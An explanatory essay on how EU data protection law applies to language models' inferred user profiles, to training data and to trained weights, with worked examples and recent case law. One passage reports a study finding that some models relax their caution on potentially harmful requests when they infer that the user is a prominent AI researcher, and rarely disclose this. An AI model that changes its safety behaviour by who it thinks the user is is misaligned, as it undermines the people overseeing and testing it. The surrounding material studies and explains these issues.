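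*Reading Between the Prompts* came closer by controlling what the user revealed. It used 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which simulated users asked three models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and teasing from friends. When a user had said nothing about themselves, the probes showed the models following stereotypes, especially about gender and race. For some groups, this continued even after the user had stated the opposite. In one example, when a man talked about clothing design, Google's Gemma 2 treated him as a woman. Shifting the activations toward the group the user had named largely corrected such errors. However, before each reading, the researchers added a sentence that began "I think the" and named the attribute, so the model may have formed its estimate only in response to that sentence.

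The best evidence about ordinary use comes from Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using real chats and a large set of adversarial prompts. Their method works in four steps:

1. Show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes that include income, political orientation and emotional state. Its probabilities for the options count as its estimate.
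2. Run the conversation again without any questions, record the activations at the last token, and compress them into a list of 128 numbers.
3. Insert these numbers into a second copy of the model, which sees a question about the user but not the conversation.
4. Adjust the compression and the insertion until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

Because the second copy never sees the conversation, whatever it gets right about the user must have come through the 128 numbers. The recorded activations come from the conversation alone, so they contained the information before anyone asked about the user.

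Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on conversations in which users stated their traits outright or gave stereotyped hints. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar conversations but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural ones, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72. These scores measure how well the probes matched the model's own estimate of the user, not the user's actual traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes to predict what real users had reported about themselves, and the best scores were around 0.4 with all groups included. The two results are compatible if models form estimates that probes can read but that are often wrong. Under the CJEU's case law, the GDPR can still apply to an inference that is wrong.

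### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts lead to different activations in language models of the usual design, and presented an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from its activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that each complete set of activations therefore has only one possible source text, so the remaining difficulty is computing that text efficiently. Activations therefore preserve everything that anyone could work out from the prompt. If a user mentions folic acid and morning sickness, a good enough probe will find signs of pregnancy in the activations, even if the model answers the user's question about spreadsheets exactly as it would for anyone else.

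To show that a model uses an estimate, researchers have to change the estimate and see whether the model's answers change. Holmov and colleagues did this by shifting the 128 numbers from one group toward another, for example from male to female. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the trait in question, compared with 21% when they edited the raw activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. In one illustration, lowering the estimated income from middle to low moves the model's travel suggestions toward cheaper options.

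These edits are imprecise, because they also changed 37% of the answers about other traits. They show only what a model does with an estimate that researchers have altered. The unaltered estimate is a weaker signal and may not have affected the original reply.

A model's ability to recognise a group can also be separated from its tendency to stereotype that group. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma 2 9B to match names and professions with a gender or a race. Switching off selected features in its activations reduced its stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising a group from a name. The same technique increased bias when the task was to match professions with levels of education, so the separation isn't reliable.

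In real conversations, the topic may affect a model's advice more than any estimate of who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about pay, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of thousands of conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest average gap was $883. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000, and the topic predicted the advice better than users' demographics did. Different advice to two users is therefore poor evidence that the model has estimated their age or ethnicity and acted on it.

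### One pregnancy, three replies

Suppose Anna has an account with a chatbot provider and asks for a weekly meal plan and a running schedule. She mentions that coffee has started to smell unbearable and that she has given up wine. She doesn't say that she is pregnant, but a probe applied to the model's activations would indicate that she probably is. The reply might mention pregnancy, be adjusted for it without mentioning it, or be the same as it would have been if the model had not inferred it.

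Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing broadly, to include any use of personal data. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, interests or behaviour. The GDPR doesn't prohibit profiling in itself, but it gives people additional rights when they are profiled, such as the right to object when the controller relies on legitimate interest.

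| | The reply mentions the pregnancy | The advice silently changes | The reply is unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is forming the estimate processing? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of handling her messages |
| Is it profiling? | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| What links the estimate to Anna? | Content and effect | Content and effect | Content at most |
| Does Article 9 cover the estimate? | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, though it may cover her messages |

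Handling Anna's messages is processing in all three cases, so the dispute is only over whether the estimate is separate personal data.

If the reply suggests decaffeinated drinks "since you may be pregnant", there is little doubt that the GDPR applies. The reply contains a readable statement about an identified person's health, and even the HmbBfDI accepted in 2024 that the GDPR covers a chatbot's output. Using Anna's messages to predict something about her health also fits the definition of profiling. The provider needs an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent, even if Anna isn't pregnant.

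In the second case, the model leaves raw fish and soft cheese out of the meal plan and suggests walking instead of running, without giving a reason. The estimate now relates to Anna through its effect as well as its content, because it changes how the model treats her. The EDPB counts a taxi firm's log as the drivers' data merely because the firm could use it to treat them differently, so an actual difference in treatment should be enough. The meal plan may also be health data in its own right. A partner who reads it could guess why the fish is missing, and the CJEU's Article 9 cases cover data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact.

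Models sometimes adapt to a user without mentioning it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models such as Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and report less confidence about their own behaviour, when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. The effects vary between models and individuals. According to Holmov and colleagues, the models in that study rarely mentioned having recognised the user.

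Anna would have difficulty proving that the plan changed because the model had estimated that she was pregnant. It may have changed because she wrote about giving up wine, which many people do for other reasons. The natural test is to run her messages again with the estimate suppressed and compare the replies. Only someone with access to the model's activations can do that, which for a commercial chatbot means the provider. Even the provider might not get a clear answer, because editing the model's representation of one trait often disturbs others.

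In the third case, Anna gets the same reply she would have got without the estimate. Nobody intended to assess her health and nothing happened to her as a result, so neither purpose nor effect links the estimate to her. Content alone is enough under *Nowak*, but only if the pattern counts as information about her.

A lawyer could avoid that question by starting with the user's messages. If activations preserve the prompt, they are her personal data, just as a scan of her letter would be. If her messages make a pregnancy probable enough, Article 9 already applies to them and arguably to the activations computed from them. Treating the model's estimate that she is pregnant as separate data would then add little. It would matter much more if a model detected something no human reader could, such as an early sign of illness in someone's phrasing. The messages would then look harmless, and the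 sensitive fact would be easy to find only in the activations.

### Does an unread estimate count?

One argument for coverage is that neither definition sets a minimum duration or requires a person to read the result, and the definition of profiling does not require anyone to record it. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a reply to the Hamburg authority, adds that storage is only one form of processing. A two-second computation that estimates someone's health could therefore qualify.

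The risk of evasion is also a strong practical argument for counting unstated inferences. Article 4(4) is about evaluating people, and a company could easily avoid it if evaluation had to end in a readable label. For example, the company could build a system that chose advertisements for pregnant women without ever producing the word "pregnant". The women would see the same advertisements as if the company had kept a list, but there would be no list to inspect.

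A provider has four main objections:

- **The estimate is temporary.** This is a weak objection to calling it processing, because the definition covers very short operations too. It is a better objection to individual rights, since nothing is left to show Anna or correct by the time she asks.
- **Nobody reads it.** No employee sees the estimate, and no other program receives it. However, people rarely read the intermediate results of automated processing, and the GDPR still applies to it.
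- **Nobody wanted it.** Article 4(4) covers the use of data "to evaluate" someone, which suggests that there must be an aim. The CJEU held in *Meta* that the controller's intention is irrelevant under Article 9, but it did not say the same about the definition of profiling.
- **There is no separate record.** The numbers that carry the pregnancy also carry the topic, the language and the tone, and no particular set of them belongs to Anna's health. The provider might compare them to the case officer's legal analysis in *YS*, which the Court distinguished from the data about the applicant.

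The most serious objection is that there is no separate record of the inference, which makes it unclear where the law's coverage would end. If every property that a probe could find counted as an inference, running a language model on almost any long message would create a profile of the writer's religion, health and politics. A spam filter built on such a model would profile everyone whose email it checked. The law would then no longer distinguish companies that evaluate people from companies that only handle their text.

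The GDPR covers automated processing and organised files, but not thoughts. A pharmacist who silently guesses that a customer is pregnant therefore hasn't broken any rule, but the same reasoning doesn't exempt a model, because everything it computes is automated. The comparison with the pharmacist does explain why many people find the third case harmless.

The most workable rule is probably to count an estimate as separate personal data once someone extracts or stores it, or once it changes how the system treats the person. That would cover the advertising system and Anna's altered meal plan but not the spam filter. The rule fits the content, purpose and effect test reasonably well, although a court that took *Nowak* literally could hold that content alone is enough. Its main weakness is that the effects of an unstated estimate are hard to detect, so a provider that never looked for them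 would seldom face a claim.

The best-known official positions on language models, the HmbBfDI's 2024 paper and the EDPB's test for AI models, do not address an estimate of a user that appears in the activations and then disappears. For now, the answer has to come from the general definitions in data protection law.

### What happens as the tools improve

The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) based its argument about weights partly on how hard they are to understand. It described a model's parameters as "complex, not fully interpretable" and impossible to adjust individually without putting the whole model at risk. But a footnote in its paper cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a model and turned it up until the chatbot talked about nothing else. This weakens the point about interpretability, because researchers could already interpret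 some of a model's internals when the authority wrote its paper.

Better probes could bring a model's activations under data protection law, as better extraction methods could for the model file. *Breyer* may not carry over directly, because it is about working out *who* a person is, while Anna's account already identifies her and better tools would let the provider find out more *about* her. But the EDPB applied the "reasonably likely means" standard to extracting information from a model's weights, and it would be natural to apply it to activations too. Staufer uses a similar test for the facts that a model has learned about identifiable people.

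The tools have improved quickly. The dashboard study needed thousands of labelled conversations for each trait. Holmov and colleagues needed no labels from users and trained a component about 0.01% of the model's size. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, so an investigator would not have to decide in advance which traits to look for. A provider with such a tool could ask what a conversation's activations contain about the user's health.

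These methods require access to the model's activations. A provider has them for its own models, and anyone with the prompt can compute them for an open-weight model. Outsiders cannot read a commercial chatbot's activations, so the provider might be the only party able to obtain the estimate. After *SRB*, that would be enough to make the provider responsible for it under data protection law.

This creates an awkward incentive not to look. A provider that has built a pregnancy probe can hardly argue that it has no means of finding the estimate, while a competitor that has never looked might. The rule would penalise the more careful company, even one that reads activations only to monitor its model for dangerous behaviour. The incentive should weaken over time, because the test depends on what is reasonably likely, not on what a particular company has chosen to build. Once a method is public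 and cheap, a provider that hasn't used it will find it much harder to argue that it has no means of finding the estimate.

Checking for the estimate also creates a new record. If the provider runs a probe on Anna's conversation and logs "pregnant: 0.87", it now holds a readable inference about her health, which the GDPR clearly covers. A regulator that wanted providers to check for sensitive estimates would have to let them create some of these records, perhaps only from test conversations or only if they deleted the records immediately.

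Tools that reliably trace which information produced a reply could also help providers, since they might show that Anna's meal plan had nothing to do with pregnancy. Today's probes can't do that, and a provider that relied on them could easily wrongly conclude that its model had profiled someone.

### Saved activations, profiles and memory

Much of the case against coverage depends on activations disappearing, but a provider can save them for research, debugging or monitoring. Deleting the user's name from the saved file may not make the activations anonymous. Work by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that someone could reconstruct the original messages from a complete set of activations, and Lermen and colleagues showed that an agent can sometimes cheaply identify a person from their writing.

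Chatbot memory is legally simpler than an inference the model never states. Many chatbots keep notes about a user between conversations, and a note such as "expecting a baby in May" is an inference recorded in plain language. The user can ask to see the note, or to have it corrected or erased, which the provider can do by editing a text file. The same is true of a conventional advertising profile.

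Some personalised systems instead turn a user's history into a derived profile that doesn't keep the original wording and that users cannot inspect. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this gives limited protection. Someone using its method, UMPeek, can infer what the system has stored about a user without opening the profile. They observe the choices an agent makes for the user, work out what information would explain them, and ask follow-up questions to decide between the remaining explanations. This worked on four benchmarks and several independently built services, regardless of how the system stored the information. Defences that reduced the leakage could also make the personalisation less useful.

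A stored profile of this kind is very likely personal data, even if it consists entirely of numbers. It persists, is linked to a particular account, and is meant to affect how the system treats that person, so the objections that an estimate is temporary or unwanted do not apply.

Activations could become hard to distinguish from profiles. Holmov and colleagues suggest that their 128 numbers might one day serve as a persistent, editable memory of the user. Suppose Anna's provider saved those numbers after the third conversation. Even though the estimate had changed nothing in that conversation, the provider would now have a stored profile that included her probable pregnancy. That profile could then affect her next meal plan.

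## Training on posts, chats and private messages

If a provider never trains on Anna's messages, its model cannot memorise them. Rules about training data are therefore the law's most direct way to limit what a model holds about particular people. They also avoid the dispute about weights, because the GDPR clearly covers the training text.

Such rules limit inferences much less, because a model can connect morning sickness with pregnancy without having been trained on anything Anna wrote. Leaving out a whole type of data, such as private messages, might make a model somewhat worse at inferring things about people, but much of what it would have learned from them is available in other data.

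### Legitimate interest, applied to training

Developers who train on web text usually rely on legitimate interest. They have to meet three conditions, which the EDPB applied to AI models in its December 2024 opinion.

Developers need an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users. This condition is easy to meet. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU accepted that a commercial interest can qualify.

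The training must also be necessary for that interest, so a developer that could get the same result with less personal data fails the test. Outsiders can rarely check this, because only the developer knows how much a given source improves the model. Training on people's phone numbers is harder to justify under this test than training on sentences about them, which a model needs in order to learn how people write.

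Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people in the data. The EDPB looks at how sensitive the data is, what could happen to those people, and whether they could reasonably expect this use. Their expectations depend partly on whether they posted publicly and whether they know the information is online. Safeguards can help the developer's interest prevail. For example, a developer might replace names, let people opt out without giving a reason, or wait between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to opt out.

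The less a model retains about individuals, the stronger the developer's case that training it is lawful, so measures against memorisation also help. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model is anonymous.

### The Cologne judgment

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and on their conversations with its chatbot. It would leave out private messages between friends and family. Users could object through a form or make their posts private. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training on public posts before it began on 27 May.

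The court refused after the brief examination that is normal in urgent proceedings. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it, because training needs so much data that nobody can anonymise it completely. It also found that the balance of interests favoured Meta, because search engines could already find the posts, Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users, and the training data would not contain direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court accepted that people who had posted before the 2024 announcement could not have expected this use, but did not treat that as decisive.

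Public posts inevitably include some about health, religion and politics. The court relied on the Article 9 exception for information that people have made public, but only for what users reveal about themselves. That exception can't cover a post in which Jane Smith's aunt writes about Jane's depression. The court held that the Article 9 prohibition applies to data about people in Jane's position only once they ask Meta to remove it. It took this idea from *GC and Others*, a CJEU ruling about search engines.

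This is the weakest part of the judgment. Jane may have no Facebook account and may never learn of the post. If she finds out after training, her request will come too late to stop the post from influencing the model. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, where the CJEU held that a single sensitive item brings a whole dataset under Article 9 if the company collected the data without separating out the sensitive items. Under the same ruling, it is no defence that Meta was not looking for anyone's sensitive data.

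Later research has also weakened the argument about direct identifiers. In the study by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent identified most of the forum users without them, so removing names is only a partial safeguard.

The parties could not appeal, and the Cologne court did not refer any questions to the CJEU. The judgment let Meta's training go ahead, but it has limited weight as a precedent.

### Scraping other people's websites

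The EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as a draft for consultation in July 2026. The guidelines cover text that private companies or their contractors copy from websites the companies do not run. They would not have settled the Cologne case, because they exclude a company's own data and Meta was using posts from its own services.

Much of the draft concerns data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a controller should process no more personal data than its purpose requires. Before collecting anything, a developer could:

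- consider whether synthetic data would serve instead
- define precise criteria for what to collect, and keep an inventory of it
- filter out certain categories of data
- leave out websites that are structurally likely to contain such data, and those that clearly oppose scraping

After collection, it could filter by syntax, using software to find strings with a recognisable format. Where feasible, it could also anonymise or pseudonymise real details, or replace them with synthetic ones.

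Phone numbers and email addresses have fixed formats, so a filter that searches for those formats can catch most of them. A sentence about someone's illness has no fixed format, so leaving a patients' forum out of the training data would probably protect its users better than any such filter.

The EDPB recommends scraping reliable sources, recording the date of each item and validating the data before training to keep the data accurate. Dates matter because facts about people change. A model trained on an undated page from 2015 may describe someone as married who has since divorced.

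The draft is less strict about informing people that their data is being scraped. A developer may not have to tell them individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it often will with scraping on this scale. But people who don't know about the scraping are unlikely to object, so an opt-out protects them less than it protects Meta's users.

Special category data is harder to deal with, because legitimate interest is not enough and a scraper has no practical way to get explicit consent. Here the EDPB also turns to *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which four people had asked Google to remove search results about them. One result linked a woman to a local mayor, and another described a man's former job as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology. Applied literally, the prohibition on processing sensitive data would have made search engines unlawful, since Google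 can't check every page in advance. The CJEU held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result.

The EDPB considers this ruling potentially relevant to sensitive data that a developer scrapes incidentally and that remains despite its precautions. The developer must have taken technical and organisational measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data, and must analyse each case separately. This is stricter than the Cologne judgment, which let Meta wait for a request. The EDPB expects a developer to act first and is lenient only about data that those measures miss.

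The EDPB's version is more sensible, because a search engine can remove a link at any time but a developer can't easily take a post out of a trained model. It still stretches the ruling, because a search engine has to index pages that other people chose to publish, while a developer has much more freedom to choose its sources. A developer's "capabilities" also grow as the tools improve. A company that sells a language model able to recognise a sentence about depression can hardly argue that it can't find such sentences in its training data.

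### Chats with an assistant

Behavioural data (records of what people do) includes chatbot conversations. Providers want to train on these because they show what users ask for and where the model fails. These chats are often more private than anything the same people would post. A single chat is unlikely to appear twice in the training data, so the model probably won't memorise it word for word, but any detail it did retain might not exist anywhere else.

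Chats are in one respect easier to handle lawfully than scraped text, because the provider has a direct relationship with the user and can explain the training and offer an opt-out. For ordinary data, the opt-out can help the provider pass the balancing test.

An opt-out is not enough for special category data, because leaving a setting unchanged is not explicit consent. The exception for information that people have made public doesn't apply either, because typing a question into a chatbot doesn't publish it. After *Lindenapotheke*, even a request for a low-sugar meal plan might count as health data. A provider that trains on chats by default therefore has to filter out a lot of data, or argue that any special category data left is incidental in the sense of *GC and Others*. That argument is weaker if the provider's model has already processed every chat.

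Much of the supervision happens before a product is launched. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in supervising many of the large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its work on AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss planned products with the Commission's supervision staff, who try to change the design before processing starts. The Commission calls this a quasi-regulatory sandbox, and it is separate from formal inquiries. The number of AI products it dealt with in this way rose significantly, partly because of generative AI. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the Commission expected more cases about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

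Acting early makes sense for AI models, because nobody needs to remove data that never went into training. But these discussions don't usually end in a public decision, so outsiders can't see exactly what a company agreed to or challenge the reasoning in court.

### Private messages and the people in them

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The Commission told them that this would be "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and would not comply with the GDPR. The companies gave clear commitments not to do it.

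Several of the companies also promised not to train on special category data, though discussions on that point continue. The Data Protection Commission did not name the companies or explain its legal reasoning in detail. Its statement is not a formal decision, and no court has reviewed it. It may still matter more to the companies than many formal decisions, because the Commission has threatened further action where necessary.

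An example illustrates the authority's concern about non-users. Suppose Ben connects an agent to his email to organise his week, and his inbox contains a message from his sister Clara about her cancer treatment. Ben can consent to the use of his own data but not hers. Data protection law doesn't apply to Ben's private correspondence with Clara, but it does apply to a company that trains on it.

An opt-out would not help Clara much. She would have to know that Ben uses an agent and which company provides it. The company would then have to recognise her in other people's inboxes. It could fairly easily exclude messages from her address, but to exclude messages about her, it would have to search everyone's mail for her name, which might be more intrusive than the training.

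A company could instead ask everyone in a conversation for consent. This might work in a messaging app where all of them have accounts, but not for email, and it would not cover people the participants only mention. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, generally requires the consent of the users concerned before anyone else intercepts or stores their communications, so Ben's agreement alone may not be enough under the directive either. It is less clear how far the directive protects messages already in his inbox.

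The workable solution is to let the agent read Clara's message to help Ben, but not to train on it. The companies have in effect committed to this. But Ben can also paste the message into an ordinary chat and ask how to reply, and the commitments may not cover text that the user supplies, because they concern data that a tool extracts from a message service. A provider could reduce the problem by filtering out passages that look like correspondence, though it would miss some.

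Public posts raise the same problem, as the example of Jane's aunt shows, and the Irish authority did not stop Meta from training on them. But someone who posts publicly expects strangers to read the post, and the people it mentions have at least some chance of finding it.

### A purpose that stays with the model

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule, which bars reusing data for an incompatible purpose, applies only to personal data. If a company trains a model that contains no personal data, the rule no longer restricts what anyone does with that model.

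Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models*, propose to close this gap by applying purpose limitation to the model itself. They worry that a model trained on data that patients gave to medical research could later help an insurer or employer assess applicants. The insurer would never receive the patients' data, but it could use the model to infer things about applicants that it could not have inferred without that data. Under the proposal, a developer would have to specify a purpose before training, and that purpose would still limit how the trained model may be used, even if the model was anonymous.

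This would address the problem Wachter and Mittelstadt identified, that people have no rights over profiles built from other people's data. It would work well for a model that detects one disease, but is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose developer wants it to help with almost anything. A purpose such as "answering users' questions" would exclude very little, while a narrow one would prevent most uses people value. The proposal also limits what people do with a model rather than what the model represents, so the medical model would still contain everything the insurer wanted.

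### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators are moving toward explicitly permitting training. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the proposal's AI provisions several times before agreeing on a negotiating mandate in October 2026.

| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council drafts, February to May 2026 | Council's mandate, October 2026 |
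|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower for organisations that cannot identify the person | Change dropped | Existing wording kept, with a new article on pseudonymised data |
| Legitimate interest for AI | New Article 88c | Article dropped in April, recital added in May | New Article 88bis |
| Sensitive data left over in datasets and models | Allowed under conditions | Kept, with stricter conditions | Kept |

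The Commission's new definition of personal data was the first part of its proposal to be removed, in an early Council compromise. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor had warned that the definition would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The governments reversed themselves twice on legitimate interest. In February, the EU's data protection authorities had argued that a special provision was unnecessary because the EDPB's 2024 opinion already allowed training on the basis of legitimate interest, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In April, the Council's second compromise dropped Article 88c, which the news service reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

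Five weeks later, the draft of 21 May, published as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), included a new recital (an explanatory passage before the binding articles) under which AI processing "may be regarded" as serving a legitimate interest. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), Denmark complained that Article 88c was still missing and that little simplification remained for AI.

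Germany and seven other countries then got a decision planned for late June postponed, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, an industry association. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. By September, a leaked Irish draft again treated AI processing as a legitimate interest, which Austria's Green party attacked as a gift to AI companies (Grüne, 2026). The governments' ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October. They agreed on 21 October, after Ireland had strengthened the protection of trade secrets, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

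### What Article 88bis would allow

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest instead of consent to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

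The article covers operating a model as well as training it, so it could also give a provider a clearer legal basis for the model's estimates of user traits, at least those, such as age, that fall outside Article 9.

The privacy campaign group noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that, in the context of AI, companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including decades-old posts and data about people who were never their customers. It also says the safeguards add nothing, because the GDPR's existing duties and right to object would apply even if the article did not mention them.

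If the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen reports, it is an overstatement to say that all such processing would automatically be lawful. But noyb correctly says that the right to object adds little. Under Article 21, people who object to processing based on legitimate interest must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can sometimes refuse. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, so the Council's version looks weaker on this point.

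EDRi (2026) made a more cautious objection to the Commission's original article. It accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid basis for training, but feared that a special provision would create a presumption of legality and weaken purpose limitation. That is plausible, since a court that already leaned toward a developer, as the Cologne court did, could treat the article as a sign that legislators wanted the balance to favour training. EDRi also objected that a rule for one technology breaks with the GDPR's technological neutrality. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia raised the same point in the Council.

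The best argument for a special article is legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the Commission's version as a gain because doubts about the legal basis had held back AI development in Europe. It also points out that the interests of developers and the people in the data sometimes overlap, for example when more varied data makes a model less biased or better at a smaller language. That overlap supports using some personal data without consent, but it doesn't show that developers need a special article, since the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis in principle.

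Article 88bis would give a company a better argument than it has now, but it would probably not overturn the Irish authority's position on private messages. The balancing test would still protect Clara, and the May recital made an exception where other laws explicitly require consent, as the ePrivacy Directive often does.

### Sensitive data that a developer cannot remove

The provision on leftover sensitive data most directly concerns what a model may contain. It would cover data that a developer took measures to avoid. According to Cornelißen, a company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

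The Council's May draft would also excuse a developer from deleting data if that required manifestly disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering a model that had memorised the data. In return, the developer would have to document its assessment and monitor whether its protective measures worked. The exception would not cover sensitive data that the developer needs or data that users enter in prompts, so it would not cover the data about Anna's pregnancy.

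This draft assumes that a model can retain personal data, which Hamburg's data protection authority denied in 2024. If the final law kept that wording, developers would find it much harder to argue that weights never contain personal data. But they would also gain a lawful way to keep such data in a model, by controlling its outputs instead of changing its weights.

The May wording might require more than an output filter, because the developer would have had to prevent the data from "being used to infer outputs" as well as from being disclosed. A filter can stop a chatbot from stating that Jane has depression, but it can't ensure that a memorised post about her depression doesn't influence what the chatbot writes about her. Cornelißen's account of the mandate mentions only keeping the data out of outputs, which is much easier.

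The mandate's new Article 25a would also help developers because, in line with *SRB*, coded data would not count as personal for a recipient that could not identify the people in it. A developer might therefore buy coded chat logs and treat them as outside the GDPR. This would be risky because the logs may contain enough detail to reveal who wrote them, and a developer of advanced AI agents is unusually well equipped to identify those people.

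### The vote and the timetable

Sources disagree about how Germany voted on the mandate. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, while noyb says that it passed with Germany's support. Rudl's account is more likely to be right, because it names all three opponents and fits Germany's earlier efforts to delay a decision. noyb may have meant that Germany supported looser rules for AI, which it could have done while rejecting the whole package. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and had proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR. None of its known objections was that the text weakened data protection too much.

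The European Parliament plans to adopt its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the Council only after that. Of its two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants a "real deregulation agenda". Ströbele Romero reports that they have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Developers will therefore have to justify at least their next few training runs under the existing law.

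## What people and regulators can demand of a trained model

Rules about training data come too late for someone whose details are already in a finished model. Under the fourth premise, that person or a regulator would have a claim over the information inside the model, not only over its outputs. The text of the GDPR supports this, because its rights apply to personal data wherever a controller keeps it. If a model's weights contain Jane Smith's phone number, her rights extend to the weights. The Hamburg authority excluded such claims in 2024 only because it thought weights contained no personal data.

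It is much less clear what a developer must do in response to such a claim. OpenAI, the subject of most known cases, has mainly offered to control outputs and filter future training data, and regulators have largely accepted this.

### Access without an index

The GDPR requires controllers to answer people in an intelligible form. A person would learn nothing from a copy of the model's weights, so a useful answer would describe what the model can output about them.

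In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model, and later complained to the Dutch data protection authority. The complaint went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, whose *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) summarises OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said that its training data has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier and found no trace of the complainant's verified email address, but acknowledged that such a search would miss other information about them. The Commission closed the case after the complainant did not reply to its last message, without ruling on whether OpenAI's answer was good enough. The search covered the training data, not the weights.

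Article 11 of the GDPR partly allows for this difficulty. A controller that can show it is unable to identify someone in its data does not have to grant access, rectification or erasure unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The person could supply an email address, but a link to a web page about them would often be more useful, because most pages that mention people don't give their email addresses.

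Probabilistic extraction could make access to the weights more practical. If Jane supplied her phone number, the developer could calculate how likely the model is to give it in answer to various questions about her, and compare that with how likely it is to give made-up numbers. None of the regulators in the cases below required a test like this. The test would also miss details Jane does not know to ask about, such as a false accusation she had never heard of.

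### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, because ChatGPT got his date of birth wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI also could not say where the date came from or what ChatGPT stored about individuals.

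The case has moved slowly. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the complaint. By January 2025 the complaint was with a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025.

noyb's other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of sons. In March 2025 noyb (2025) asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model, meaning to train it further, so that it would give accurate results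 about him. It also requested a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine. OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a template.

ChatGPT could search the web by then, and noyb acknowledged that the chatbot had probably become less likely to repeat the story. noyb's remaining concern is that the false information may persist inside the system even if users no longer see it. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) also covers this concern. Ireland had taken the lead on this case too by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

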